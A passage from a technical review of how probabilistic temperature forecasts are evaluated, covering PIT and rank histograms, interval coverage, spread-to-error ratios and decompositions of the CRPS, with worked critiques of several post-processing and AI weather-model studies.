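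### PIT and rank histograms

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed temperature. For a normal forecast distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, a reading of 23 °C has a PIT value of 0.93. If the forecasts are calibrated, 10% of the PIT values should fall below 0.1, another 10% between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values should be flat.

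Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen illustrate the common departures with 100,000 simulated observations. The first four rows below are their cases, converted to a true standard deviation of 2 °C, with the shares calculated from the normal distribution:

| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle two tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |
| 1 °C too warm | 22% | 18% | 4% | slopes down to the right |
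| Spread of 1.5 °C | 17% | 15% | 17% | U |
| Spread of 4 °C | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | dome |
| 2 °C too warm on half the days, 2 °C too cold on the rest | 20% | 12% | 20% | U |

When a forecast is too warm, most observations fall in the lower half of its distribution, so the histogram slopes. When the spread is too narrow, too many observations fall in the tails, so the histogram is U-shaped. The last row is easy to mistake for a narrow forecast because its histogram has the same shape. Its spread is right for the errors that remain once the bias is removed, and the U shape comes from two biases that cancel on average.

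A rank histogram serves the same purpose for an ensemble. It shows how often the observation falls below all the members, between each adjacent pair, or above them all (section 1), and it too should be flat.

A model that covers both mountains and plains could plausibly have biases of opposite sign in the two. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (Inoue and Kawabata, 2025) cites Thomas Hamill's warning that a single histogram for a whole region can hide such conditional biases. It therefore shows separate histograms for land above and below 200 m for its 51-member temperature forecasts over central Japan. Histograms can also be split by season or time of day for the same reason.

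Small samples make histograms hard to read. With 1,000 independent forecasts and ten bars, each bar should hold about 100 cases, but chance alone will often move it to 90 or 110. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen compared five forecasts of a normally distributed quantity in a sample of that size. By eye, only the Gumbel forecast, which has a skewed distribution, was clearly wrong. A chi-square test also rejected two others. The test adds up, over the bars, the squared difference between the actual and expected count divided by the expected count:

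χ² = Σᵢ (mᵢ − f)²/f

The test assumes that cases are independent. Temperature errors at neighbouring stations or on consecutive days tend to be similar, so the test will reject too many good forecasts unless the evaluator accounts for this dependence.

A flat histogram doesn't show that a forecast is useful, since climatology has one too.

### Coverage and width

Coverage is easier to report than a histogram and often sufficient. Because coverage alone doesn't measure sharpness (section 1), an evaluator should also report the interval's average width, as *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation* (2021) does for wind.

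Bias also lowers coverage. If a forecast has the right spread but is too cold by one standard deviation, its 90% interval contains only 74% of the observations. Counting the misses on each side identifies the cause, because 26% of the observations fall above the interval and only 0.4% below it. If the spread were too narrow instead, about as many observations would fall above the interval as below it.

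Reporting two interval levels also helps, because a forecast with the wrong shape can have 50% intervals that are too wide and 90% intervals that are too narrow, as the normal fits in section 4 do.

### Spread compared with RMSE

Another common check divides the typical spread by the RMSE of the predictive mean:

ratio = √(average of sᵢ²) / RMSE

where sᵢ is the stated spread in case i. For a calibrated forecast the ratio is 1. A value of 0.7 means that the spread is too small for the errors, and a value of 1.3 that it is too large.

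The ratio needs a correction for small ensembles. The average of a few members is an imprecise estimate of the predictive mean, which adds to the RMSE, and their variance underestimates the true variance if you divide by the number of members, N, to calculate it. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) corrects for both by multiplying the ratio by √[(N + 1)/(N − 1)]. Without this factor, a perfect five-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.82 and a perfect 50-member ensemble 0.98.

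The ratio can equal 1 even when the spread is wrong every day. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C at a coastal station and 2 °C at an Alpine one, and that a model has the two spreads the wrong way round:

| | Coast | Alps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated spread | 2 °C | 1 °C | 1.58 °C |
| RMSE | 1 °C | 2 °C | 1.58 °C |
| Spread/RMSE | 2.0 | 0.5 | **1.0** |
| Inside the 90% interval | 99.9% | 59% | 79% |
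| CRPS/MAE | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

(The combined spread is the square root of the average variance.) Here the problem shows up in both the pooled CRPS/MAE and the coverage, but not in the spread ratio. The same swap could happen between calm and unsettled days at a single station.

The remedy is to group the forecasts by their stated spread and compare the spread with the RMSE in each group. Leutbecher teaches this method at ECMWF, using the ensemble's variance and the squared error of its mean. In the example, the group with a spread of 1 °C would have an RMSE of 2 °C, and the group with a spread of 2 °C would have an RMSE of 1 °C. The CRPS may not reveal this problem, because Leutbecher and Haiden (2020) found that it was only weakly sensitive to day-to-day variations in ensemble spread.

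Errors in the observations can also make a good forecast look too narrow. Inoue and Kawabata compare their forecasts with a temperature map that the Japan Meteorological Agency estimates from station readings. At stations left out of the calculation, the map had an RMSE of 1.19 °C. If an ideal ensemble had a spread of 1.5 °C and the map's errors were independent of the forecast's, the measured RMSE would be √(1.5² + 1.19²) = 1.91 °C and the ratio only 0.78. (The real effect is probably smaller, because Inoue and Kawabata average the map over 5 km squares.)

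Inoue and Kawabata argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between their original and corrected ensembles, since both are compared with the same map. But it could affect which ratio is closer to 1. In the example, an ensemble with a spread of 1.9 °C would appear almost perfectly calibrated, and the ideal one would appear too narrow. Leutbecher's solution is to add random noise with the same distribution as the observation error to each member before verifying the ensemble.

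### Splitting the mean CRPS

The checks so far identify a fault but don't show how much of the CRPS it accounts for. Meteorologists answer that by splitting the mean score into three parts:

mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always issuing the overall distribution of the observations as the forecast. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that score after recalibration. Miscalibration is how much recalibration would improve the forecasts' own score.

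The idea comes from Allan Murphy's 1973 split of the Brier score. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of frost on 50 nights, of which 10 have frost, and a 70% chance on another 50 nights, of which 30 have frost. Its mean Brier score is 0.21. Replacing these forecasts with the observed frequencies of 20% and 60% lowers the score to 0.20, so miscalibration is 0.01. Always forecasting the overall frequency of 40% would score 0.24, so uncertainty is 0.24 and discrimination is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. The model's score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

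The same calculation explains the reversed ranking in section 4, where model A had the smaller errors but a spread of only 0.5 °C. If the station's climatology has a standard deviation of 4 °C, as in section 1, and the evaluator has unlimited data, the split is:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.234 °C | **0 °C** |
| Discrimination | **1.128 °C** | 1.016 °C |
| Uncertainty | 2.257 °C | 2.257 °C |
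| Mean CRPS | 1.363 °C | **1.241 °C** |

Model A distinguishes warm days from cold ones better, but it loses more through miscalibration than it gains from this. A modeller should correct A's spread instead of discarding the model.

Recalibrated forecasts are harder to find with real data. The Brier example was simple because the model repeated the same two probabilities, but temperature distributions almost never repeat exactly, so grouping identical forecasts leaves most groups with one observation. If every group has only one, each recalibrated forecast is just that observation and has a CRPS of zero, and the calculation attributes the whole score to miscalibration.

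Hersbach avoided this in 2000 by working with the gaps between ensemble members. For m members in ascending order, the ensemble gives a probability of ℓ/m to temperatures below any point in the gap between members ℓ and ℓ + 1. His miscalibration term compares this with o_ℓ, roughly how often the observation fell below the middle of that gap:

miscalibration = Σ_ℓ g_ℓ (ℓ/m − o_ℓ)²

where g_ℓ is the average width of the gap in degrees. Two outer terms cover observations beyond the ensemble. Uncertainty is the score of the overall distribution, and discrimination is whatever remains.

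Hersbach's miscalibration term is related to the rank histogram, but Leutbecher notes that they aren't identical, because wide gaps between ensemble members count more in the miscalibration term. He also warns that the components are not additive. Averaging the mean CRPS of two equally large samples gives the score of the combined sample, but averaging their miscalibration terms doesn't generally give the combined miscalibration.

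Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, identify more serious faults. Discrimination can be negative, and it need not be zero for a model that issues the same forecast every day. They propose a different split, which uses the isotonic regression that Henzi and colleagues developed (section 3). It works as follows:

1. Put the forecasts in order where possible. One forecast counts as warmer than another if it gives an equal or higher probability of exceeding every temperature.
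2. Find the set of distributions with the lowest mean CRPS on the observations, under the constraint that a warmer forecast can't receive a cooler distribution. These are the recalibrated forecasts.
3. Calculate the mean CRPS of the original forecasts, of the recalibrated forecasts, and of the overall distribution of the observations.
4. Subtract the recalibrated score from the original score to get miscalibration, and from the score of the overall distribution to get discrimination.

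Neither difference can be negative. The original forecasts and the overall distribution issued every day both satisfy the constraint in step 2, so neither can score better than the set with the lowest CRPS. This holds only if the evaluator recalibrates and scores on the same data. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) fits the recalibration on one period and scores it on another, and notes that small negative values can then arise.

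Normal forecasts need an extra step because the cumulative distribution functions of two normal distributions with different spreads always cross. For example, a forecast of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C and one of 25 °C with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C cross at 0 °C, ten standard deviations below both means. The second forecast is warmer overall but gives a higher probability of temperatures below any threshold under 0 °C, so the rule in step 1 can't order them. If this affects most pairs, the recalibrated forecasts again just reproduce the observations. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut off the distributions outside a range that includes all the observations, chosen so that the mean CRPS changes by less than a thousandth. Two forecasts of 20 °C with different spreads still can't be ordered, because they cross at 20 °C.

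Arnold and colleagues applied the method to rain and to standard regression datasets, not to temperature. ECMWF's raw ensemble discriminated very well between wet and dry days at four European airports and cities, but it was poorly calibrated. Its one-day forecasts for Frankfurt had a mean CRPS of 0.75 mm, or 0.34 for miscalibration, minus 0.80 for discrimination, plus 1.21 for uncertainty. For the same forecasts, a modified form of Hersbach's method gave a miscalibration term of only 0.08 mm. The term therefore depends heavily on the method, so comparisons between models make sense only when they use the same method.

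The regression datasets are more relevant to choosing a probabilistic regression model. On these datasets, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network many times with random parts switched off, had high discrimination but poor calibration. A normal distribution with one constant variance around the network's prediction did surprisingly well, usually with low values of both terms.

A similar split exists for prediction intervals. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) tests whether coverage holds for each kind of interval instead of only on average. It uses the interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the observed value.

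### A Swiss model with good scores and narrow intervals

*Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling* (Passos, 2026) shows why these checks are worth making. This student project at ETH Zürich uses a weather dataset with a resolution of about 11 km to estimate daily maximum temperature across Switzerland at about 1 km. A neural network uses the coarse temperatures and terrain details to predict a mean and standard deviation for each point. Passos trained the network by maximum likelihood, assuming a normal distribution, and tested it on days left out of training.

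| Model | MAE | RMSE | CRPS | CRPS/MAE | MAE − CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of data, 10 training passes | 2.09 °C | 2.67 °C | 1.90 °C | 0.91 | 0.19 °C |
| One year, 30 passes | 1.64 °C | 2.08 °C | 1.49 °C | 0.91 | 0.15 °C |
| One year, 100 passes | 1.62 °C | 2.05 °C | 1.48 °C | 0.91 | 0.14 °C |
| Ten years, 30 passes | **1.31 °C** | **1.71 °C** | **1.21 °C** | 0.92 | 0.10 °C |

All three scores rank the four models in the same order, and the best model has a skill score of 0.524 relative to simple interpolation of the coarse temperatures. But its 90% intervals contain only 16.5% of the observations, and no model's intervals contain more than 20%.

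The best model's CRPS/MAE ratio is 0.92 instead of about 0.71. If the errors are normal, its spread is either 0.12 times the right size (roughly 0.19 °C) or 2.5 times (roughly 4.1 °C). The low coverage rules out the larger value, so the spread is too narrow. A spread 0.12 times the right size would give a coverage of 15% and errors with a standard deviation 8.5 times the stated spread, close to the 16.5% and 8.7 that Passos reports.

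With the right spread, the model's CRPS would be about 0.707 times its MAE of 1.31 °C, or 0.93 °C. It would be 0.94 °C if the errors were logistic, which fits the model's MAE/RMSE of 0.77 better. The interpolated temperatures are single numbers, so their CRPS equals their MAE of about 2.54 °C, and the model's skill relative to them would rise from 0.52 to about 0.64. If the model issued only its mean, its skill would be 0.48. Nearly all of the published skill therefore comes from better point forecasts, and the stated uncertainty adds only 0.04 of a possible 0.15.

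Passos attributes the overconfidence to the likelihood used in training and suggests a CRPS loss instead. This is doubtful, because likelihood penalises narrow forecasts more severely than the CRPS does. (The project's explanation of the formula has the two penalties the wrong way round. The squared-error term punishes overconfidence, and the logarithm of the spread punishes underconfidence.)

A more likely cause is a missing unit conversion. The network was trained on temperatures divided by their standard deviation, and its MAE on held-out days was about 0.141 in those units. Since the same errors averaged 1.31 °C, one unit is about 9.3 °C. The RMSE is then about 0.18 units, almost the same number as the spread inferred from the scores, 0.19 °C. The training results also support this explanation. With about the right spread, the average negative log-likelihood should be near −0.27, and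 Passos reports about −0.25 on held-out days. With a spread 8.7 times too small, the average would have been about +35. The evaluation therefore probably treated a spread in normalised units as degrees. Checking the code would settle this, and the fix would be to multiply the spread by 9.3, with no retraining.

Passos also gave the network only 20 of its usual 1,769 input points, which raised the MAE to 4.93 °C and the CRPS to 4.83 °C. The difference between them was still 0.10 °C, so the spread had hardly changed while the errors had nearly quadrupled. The errors' standard deviation was 35 times the stated spread, so multiplying the spread by 9.3 would still leave it almost four times too small.

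Passos also reports a correlation of 0.74 between the stated spread and the absolute error, and concludes that the spread is a reliable guide to which predictions are better. This correlation seems too high for individual forecasts. With normal errors and an MAE/RMSE of 0.77, even a perfect spread would have a correlation of only about 0.35, because many uncertain forecasts turn out close to the truth by luck. Passos probably correlated the average spread with the average error at each point on the map. In that case, the result shows that the spread is larger in places where temperature is harder to predict, but not whether it also increases on harder days.

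### Score patterns and how to check them

The numerical benchmarks in this table assume roughly normal errors.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS/MAE near 0.71 and MAE/RMSE near 0.80 | Spread about right and errors of similar size every day, though a constant bias is possible | Mean error near zero and a flat PIT histogram |
| CRPS/MAE near 0.71 but MAE/RMSE well below 0.80 | Some days or places are harder to forecast, and the spread reflects this | Spread matches RMSE in groups sorted by stated spread |
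| CRPS/MAE well above 0.71 and low coverage | Spread too narrow | U-shaped histogram within each season and region, and spread/RMSE below 1 |
| CRPS/MAE well above 0.71 and high coverage | Spread too wide | Domed histogram and spread/RMSE above 1 |
| CRPS/MAE well above 0.71 but spread/RMSE near 1 | Spread too wide in some cases and too narrow in others, or errors with heavy tails | Spread differs from RMSE in the sorted groups; if it doesn't, compare coverage at 50% and 90% |
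| CRPS almost equal to MAE, with very low coverage | Almost no spread, or a spread in the wrong units | Average stated spread in degrees, next to the RMSE |
| Low coverage, with most misses on one side | Bias | Mean error and a sloping histogram |
| Lower MAE than a rival but higher RMSE | A few large misses | The largest errors, listed by date and station |
| Lower MAE and RMSE than a rival but higher CRPS | Better point forecasts with a faulty spread | Higher discrimination and higher miscalibration in the split of the CRPS |

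## What temperature studies found

In September 2026, Lakatos published the most complete comparison of CRPS, MAE and RMSE for temperature forecasts, covering a raw ensemble and six post-processing models. At stations used in training, the forecasts ranked in the same order on all three scores. At stations not used in training, several models had a better CRPS than the raw ensemble but a worse MAE and RMSE.

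### Stations the models had never seen

Post-processing models learn from past forecast errors, but most places have no weather station to record them. To test how well the corrections work at such places, Lakatos took 48-hour forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for 99 German stations, trained the models on observations from 69 of them, and used the other 30 only for testing. The scores cover 2 March to 31 December 2016.

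Three of the models are versions of EMOS. The regional version fits one set of coefficients to all 69 stations, the clustered version fits one set to each group of similar stations, and the local version fits a set to every station. For an unseen station, the clustered and local versions use the coefficients of the most similar group or station. The other three models are neural networks: a distributional regression network, a graph neural network that passes information between stations up to 50 km apart, and a Transformer, which learns how much weight to give each station's information when processing every other station. All six models output a normal distribution.

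Lakatos ran each model with few predictors, only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's temperatures, and again with 41 predictors, such as cloud cover and altitude. With few predictors, the results at the 30 unseen stations were:

| Forecast | CRPS | MAE | RMSE | Width of 96% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional EMOS | **0.971 °C** | **1.333 °C** | **1.782 °C** | 7.27 °C | 95.0% |
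| Transformer | 0.989 °C | 1.362 °C | 1.815 °C | 7.56 °C | 95.2% |
| Distributional regression network | 0.996 °C | 1.362 °C | 1.816 °C | 8.18 °C | 96.2% |
| Clustered EMOS | 0.998 °C | 1.379 °C | 1.831 °C | 6.91 °C | 93.7% |
| Graph neural network | 1.015 °C | 1.404 °C | 1.873 °C | 7.68 °C | 95.4% |
| Local EMOS | 1.040 °C | 1.412 °C | 1.909 °C | 6.87 °C | 91.7% |
| Raw ensemble | 1.102 °C | 1.371 °C | 1.815 °C | 2.94 °C | 60.7% |

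(The exact level of the intervals is 96.08%, to match the range of a calibrated 50-member ensemble.)

Regional EMOS ranks first on every score. The Transformer and the distributional regression network have almost identical point errors. The Transformer's MAE is 0.01% higher and its RMSE is 0.07% lower. But its CRPS is 0.66% lower, a small but statistically significant difference.

The Transformer's narrower spread accounts for between a third and three quarters of this difference. In a normal distribution, a 96.08% interval is 4.12 standard deviations wide, so the interval widths imply an average spread of about 1.83 °C for the Transformer and 1.98 °C for the distributional regression network. The Transformer's spread is within 1% of its RMSE, while the network's is 9% above its own. With these spreads, the formula from section 4 gives the Transformer a CRPS 0.2% lower if the errors are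 normal with the observed RMSE, or 0.5% lower if they are normal with the observed MAE. The rest of the difference may come from a spread better matched to the day or place.

Yet the distributional regression network has the better coverage, 96.2% against 95.2%. The errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, since their MAE/RMSE ratio is 0.75 and a normal distribution's is 0.80. As a result, a spread wide enough to cover the right share of large errors is too wide for ordinary days, which have more weight in the CRPS. The two ways of fitting a normal distribution in section 4 led to the same conflict between coverage and CRPS.

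The pattern was the same with 41 predictors. At the unseen stations, the Transformer's CRPS was 0.6% lower than the network's and its intervals were 6% narrower. Its MAE was 0.09% lower, but its RMSE was 0.16% higher.

### When the raw ensemble had the smaller errors

Comparisons with the raw ensemble produced much larger disagreements. This table shows how four of the post-processed forecasts compared with it at unseen stations:

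| Forecast | CRPS | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered EMOS, few predictors | 9.4% lower | 0.6% higher | 0.9% higher |
| Graph neural network, few predictors | 7.9% lower | 2.4% higher | 3.2% higher |
| Local EMOS, few predictors | 5.6% lower | 3.0% higher | 5.2% higher |
| Local EMOS, many predictors | 3.3% lower | 6.7% higher | 7.5% higher |

Corrections learned elsewhere made these point forecasts slightly worse but still improved the CRPS, because the raw ensemble was so overconfident. The raw ensemble's CRPS/MAE ratio of 0.80 and low coverage imply, by the formula in section 5, a spread about 0.37 times the right size. Its range gives nearly the same answer. Fifty draws from a normal distribution span about 4.5 standard deviations on average, so a range of 2.94 °C implies a spread of about 0.65 °C, or 0.36 times the RMSE.

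If errors are normally distributed, a spread that narrow would give the raw ensemble a worse CRPS than any well-calibrated model whose RMSE is up to about 14% higher. All four forecasts in the table are within that limit.

The raw ensemble's median was still useful at unseen stations. The post-processed forecasts there had CRPS/MAE ratios of about 0.73. If the raw ensemble had kept its median, and so its MAE of 1.371 °C, but reached the same ratio, its CRPS would have been 0.73 × 1.371 = 1.00 °C, about the same as the distributional regression network's. With few predictors, nearly all of that network's advantage at these stations therefore came from a better spread, so it would have offered almost no benefit to someone who needed only a single temperature for a place without a station.

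### The test stations mattered more than the score

The choice of stations changed the ranking of the post-processing models far more than the choice of score. Each cell in this table gives the CRPS, followed by the model's rank among the six:

| Model | Few predictors, seen stations | Few predictors, unseen | Many predictors, seen stations | Many predictors, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local EMOS | 0.858 °C (1) | 1.040 °C (6) | 0.782 °C (3) | 1.066 °C (6) |
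| Graph neural network | 0.962 °C (2) | 1.015 °C (5) | 0.769 °C (2) | 0.945 °C (5) |
| Clustered EMOS | 0.973 °C (3) | 0.998 °C (4) | 0.866 °C (5) | 0.919 °C (4) |
| Regional EMOS | 0.992 °C (4) | 0.971 °C (1) | 0.894 °C (6) | 0.889 °C (3) |
| Transformer | 1.002 °C (5) | 0.989 °C (2) | 0.760 °C (1) | 0.869 °C (1) |
| Distributional regression network | 1.006 °C (6) | 0.996 °C (3) | 0.790 °C (4) | 0.874 °C (2) |

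At the seen stations, RMSE and MAE rank the methods exactly as the CRPS does. With few predictors, they also rank local EMOS first at the seen stations and last at the unseen ones. Local EMOS corrects the peculiarities of one station very well, but those corrections don't suit another. With many predictors, its RMSE was 39% higher at unseen stations than at seen ones. Its intervals stayed about 7 °C wide and contained 98% of the observations at the seen stations and 92% at the unseen ones.

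The graph neural network has a similar weakness. It links stations by horizontal distance alone, and Lakatos found that it did badly on the Feldberg, a 1,490 m mountain in the Black Forest. At Erfurt-Weimar, which was not in the training data but had two training stations within 50 km, its MAE was 17% lower and its RMSE 19% lower than the distributional regression network's.

Good coverage didn't guarantee a good CRPS either. With many predictors, the intervals of clustered EMOS contained 96.3% of the observations at unseen stations, almost exactly the target, against 92.1% for the Transformer. But the Transformer had the better CRPS, and also had intervals about 2 °C narrower and a 5% lower MAE. A modeller who chose the Transformer would still have reason to widen its intervals.

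These experiments build on *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, in which Rasp and Lerch used the same ECMWF ensemble and tested their models at 499 German stations in 2016. The mean CRPS was 1.16 °C for the raw ensemble, 0.90 °C for local EMOS, 0.80 °C for local EMOS with boosted predictors and 0.78 °C for the best network. Rasp and Lerch didn't report RMSE or MAE, so their results can't show whether the rankings agree. They did report that post-processing raised the ratio of spread to error from 0.51 to 0.95, which suggests that much of the gain came from the spread there too. (The ratio of 0.51 is higher than the estimate of 0.37 above, perhaps because they averaged the errors differently.)

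### Does the shape of the distribution matter?

All of Lakatos's models assumed a normal distribution. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, tested whether dropping that assumption helps. Their network outputs 19 quantiles, from the 5% to the 95% level. They trained it on the quantile loss plus a penalty whenever a lower quantile exceeds a higher one, since such a forecast would not be a valid distribution.

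One study trained a separate network for each of 1,501 weather stations around the world, using data from 1960 to 2010 for training and from 2016 to 2020 for testing. Each network estimates a day's maximum temperature from that day's sea-level air pressure and the heights of two pressure surfaces further up. This makes the task regression rather than forecasting, but the same scores apply.

The quantile network's main competitor was a neural network that outputs a normal distribution and is trained by maximum likelihood. The quantile network had the lower mean CRPS at 836 stations, or 56%, but the difference was statistically significant at only 19. Both networks can represent curved relationships between pressure and temperature. Linear quantile regression, which can't, had a higher CRPS than the quantile network at more than nine in ten stations, and the difference was significant at 950.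 For temperature, allowing curved relationships evidently lowered CRPS more than allowing a non-normal distribution did.

The quantile network gained most in the southeastern United States and Alaska. In Tampa, for example, its distributions had a long tail towards low temperatures, which allowed for rare cold days in winter. A normal distribution can only allow for them by widening on both sides. The quantile network was also better calibrated, with PIT histograms closer to flat than the normal network's at 278 of 350 stations across the Americas.

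The normal network did better in much of Southeast Asia, southeastern China, Siberia and India. Brettin and Zanna noticed that it tended to do better where the inputs explained either almost none or almost all of the variation in temperature. At stations where the inputs explained 30% to 70% of the variation, the quantile network had the lower CRPS 73% of the time. Their explanation is that the normal distribution makes the fewest assumptions when little is known beyond a mean and a variance. A simpler possibility is that estimating 19 quantiles takes more data than estimating two parameters, and the extra flexibility doesn't help enough to make up for this where the remaining errors are close to normal.

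The small number of significant differences doesn't prove that the normal shape is right at the other stations. In one of the study's simulations, which used a bounded and clearly non-normal distribution, the CRPS needed about 1,000 observations to distinguish the normal network from the true distribution. Each weather station had only 1,107 to 1,827 test days, and real departures from normality are often subtler.

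Brettin and Zanna compared their probabilistic models with a network trained on squared error, which outputs one number. All the probabilistic models had a lower CRPS than this network at more than 99% of stations. The study didn't calculate RMSE or MAE for the stations, and the lower CRPS is only weak evidence about the point forecasts, because adding a suitable spread to a single number lowers its CRPS without moving the centre (section 3). For rainfall, which a normal distribution fits badly, the network that predicted a normal distribution scored worse than the single-number forecasts.

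### Pools and blends

Forecasters often combine models instead of choosing one. In a linear pool, the combined distribution function is a weighted average, wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂. Expanding the square in the definition of the CRPS gives

CRPS(pool) = w CRPS(F₁) + (1 − w) CRPS(F₂) − w(1 − w) ∫ [F₁(x) − F₂(x)]² dx

The same algebra applies to the squared error of the pooled mean, with m₁ and m₂ as the two means:

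(error of pool)² = w(y − m₁)² + (1 − w)(y − m₂)² − w(1 − w)(m₁ − m₂)²

Neither of the final terms can make the score worse, so a pool's squared error and CRPS are each at least as good as the weighted average of its members' scores. The pool can also beat the better member if the two members' forecasts differ enough. A pool that improves squared error should therefore often improve the CRPS too.

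In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used the Australian weather bureau's operational software to post-process three ECMWF forecasts: a single AI forecast and two physics-based ones, HRES and the ensemble. The software corrects biases using data from the previous 30 days. It turns a single forecast into probabilities by measuring how far the forecast is from each of a series of temperature thresholds, then adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies. The test covered 569 stations over about 16 weeks from April 2024, with forecasts up to ten days ahead.

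The AI model had a lower squared error for temperature than HRES after the first few days, as in the earlier version of this study cited in section 2. Its CRPS was close to that of the physics-based ensemble early in the forecast period. This is impressive for a model that supplied only one forecast at a time, and it shows how much uncertainty a forecaster can estimate from past errors alone.

A blend of all three forecasts was significantly better overall than a blend of the two physics-based ones, on both squared error and the CRPS. Trotta and colleagues had chosen the weights to minimise squared error, so the lower CRPS wasn't simply the result of training on the CRPS. The three-model blend was also less sharp, but its score still improved because the benefit of the extra model outweighed the loss of sharpness.

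Before calculating squared error, Trotta and colleagues adjusted the expected temperature for the difference in altitude between each station and the forecast grid, by about 1 °C per 100 m. They didn't adjust the probabilities used for the CRPS, which makes the two temperature scores less comparable than they look. The mismatch affects every model, so it probably didn't change their order much, but it may have made the differences between them harder to see.

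Lakatos's pools show that blending can also fail. Each combined local EMOS with one of the neural networks, all using many predictors. The standard pool used one weight for all stations, while an altitude-aware version used separate weights for stations below 300 m, from 300 to 700 m, and above. At the unseen stations, the mean CRPS was:

| Network | Network alone | Standard pool | Altitude-aware pool |
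|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional regression network | **0.874 °C** | 0.905 °C | 0.881 °C |
| Transformer | 0.869 °C | 0.871 °C | **0.861 °C** |
| Graph neural network | 0.945 °C | 0.922 °C | **0.909 °C** |

At the seen stations, both kinds of pool had a CRPS 3% to 4% lower than the network alone. But Lakatos chose the weights at those stations, where local EMOS performed about as well as the networks. At unseen stations, local EMOS had a CRPS of 1.066 °C, so the pools probably gave it too much weight. Separate weights by altitude helped in all three cases, but the distributional regression network alone was still better. Lakatos scored the pools only by CRPS, so it is unclear whether their point forecasts improved.

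### Training over several time steps

Another kind of disagreement arises when evaluators compute RMSE on a single forecast and the CRPS on an ensemble of such forecasts. In a journal article published in April 2025, Brenowitz and colleagues built these ensembles by pooling nine forecasts for each date, started 12 hours apart, from two days before the nominal start to two days after it. Nobody could issue such an ensemble in practice, because some members start in the future, but it needs no tuning, so the same method can be used for every model.

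Brenowitz and colleagues used it to study a common training method. An AI weather model usually predicts six hours ahead, then uses its own output as the input for the next step. Developers can train it on one step at a time, or let it run for several steps and minimise the squared error over all of them. Starting from a model trained on one step, they extended the training to 2, 3, 5, 9 and finally 11 steps, or almost three days.

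For temperature about 1.5 km above the ground, longer training clearly reduced the RMSE of single forecasts, but it improved the CRPS of the ensembles and the RMSE of the ensemble mean much less. The ensemble spread fell sharply, and it also fell relative to the error with each increase in training length. These results come from the smoothing described in section 2. Averaging an ensemble also smooths the forecasts, so it helps less when the model has already smoothed them.

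Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that training over many steps damages calibration, and the drop in spread supports this for several variables. Whether the training harms probabilistic skill as a whole is less clear, because they compare RMSE and CRPS across training lengths only for this one temperature variable, and its CRPS still improved a little.

Even that small improvement is uncertain, because the experiment used the ordinary CRPS instead of the fair version. The ordinary score favours less spread in small ensembles. With nine independent members from a normal distribution, it exceeds the fair score by about 0.063 times the spread. If a calibrated ensemble lost a fifth of its spread, the decrease in this extra term alone would lower the ordinary CRPS by about 2%. The fair CRPS might therefore have stayed the same or even worsened.

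The comparison between finished models is more reliable in this respect, because it used the fair CRPS. GraphCast's lead on RMSE largely disappeared when the forecasts became ensembles (Section 2), and GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES were also almost tied on the CRPS. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS at many lead times for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. RMSE and the CRPS therefore gave similar results once both used the ensemble. The misleading ranking came from scoring a single run as if it were the predictive mean.

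### A benchmark without the CRPS

Some temperature benchmarks evaluate uncertainty in other ways. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) trained boosted trees to predict a mean and variance for temperature from 123 weather variables, along with time, location and climate type. The training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates. Half of the test data resembled the training data, and the other half came from snowy and polar climates later in the year.

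Pooling ten models reduced RMSE from 2.16 to 2.00 °C (about 7%) and MAE from 1.56 to 1.44 °C (about 8%). To evaluate the uncertainty estimates, Malinin and colleagues imagined an expert who replaces predictions with the true temperature, starting with the most uncertain ones. They plotted the remaining squared error against the share of predictions kept. The area under this curve is small if the errors are small, or if the predictions with the largest errors also have the highest estimated uncertainty. The area fell from 2.32 for a single model to 1.34 for the pool, a drop of 42%.

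That drop is much larger than the fall in RMSE because the single model's variances were almost useless for choosing which predictions to replace first. Replacing predictions in random order would give an area of half the mean squared error, or 2.16²/2 = 2.33, which is practically the single model's result. The pool's area was 1.34, well below the 2.00 that a random order would give. The pool's variance grows where its models disagree, which probably helped to identify unfamiliar climates.

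The area depends only on the order of the variances, so doubling every standard deviation would leave it unchanged but make the CRPS worse. A model could therefore do well on the area even if its intervals were far too wide or too narrow.

### How often the scores disagreed

Only Lakatos's study gives all three scores for a set of probabilistic temperature forecasts. It covers the raw ensemble and six models, with two sets of predictors, at seen and unseen stations, which gives 84 pairs of forecasts to compare. In seven pairs, all at unseen stations, the forecast with the better CRPS has the worse RMSE or MAE. In three of these, the two forecasts differ by less than 0.2% on the conflicting point score, which is effectively a tie. The other four are the comparisons with the raw ensemble described above, where post-processing has the better CRPS by 3% to 9% and the raw ensemble has the better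 point scores by 1% to 8%.

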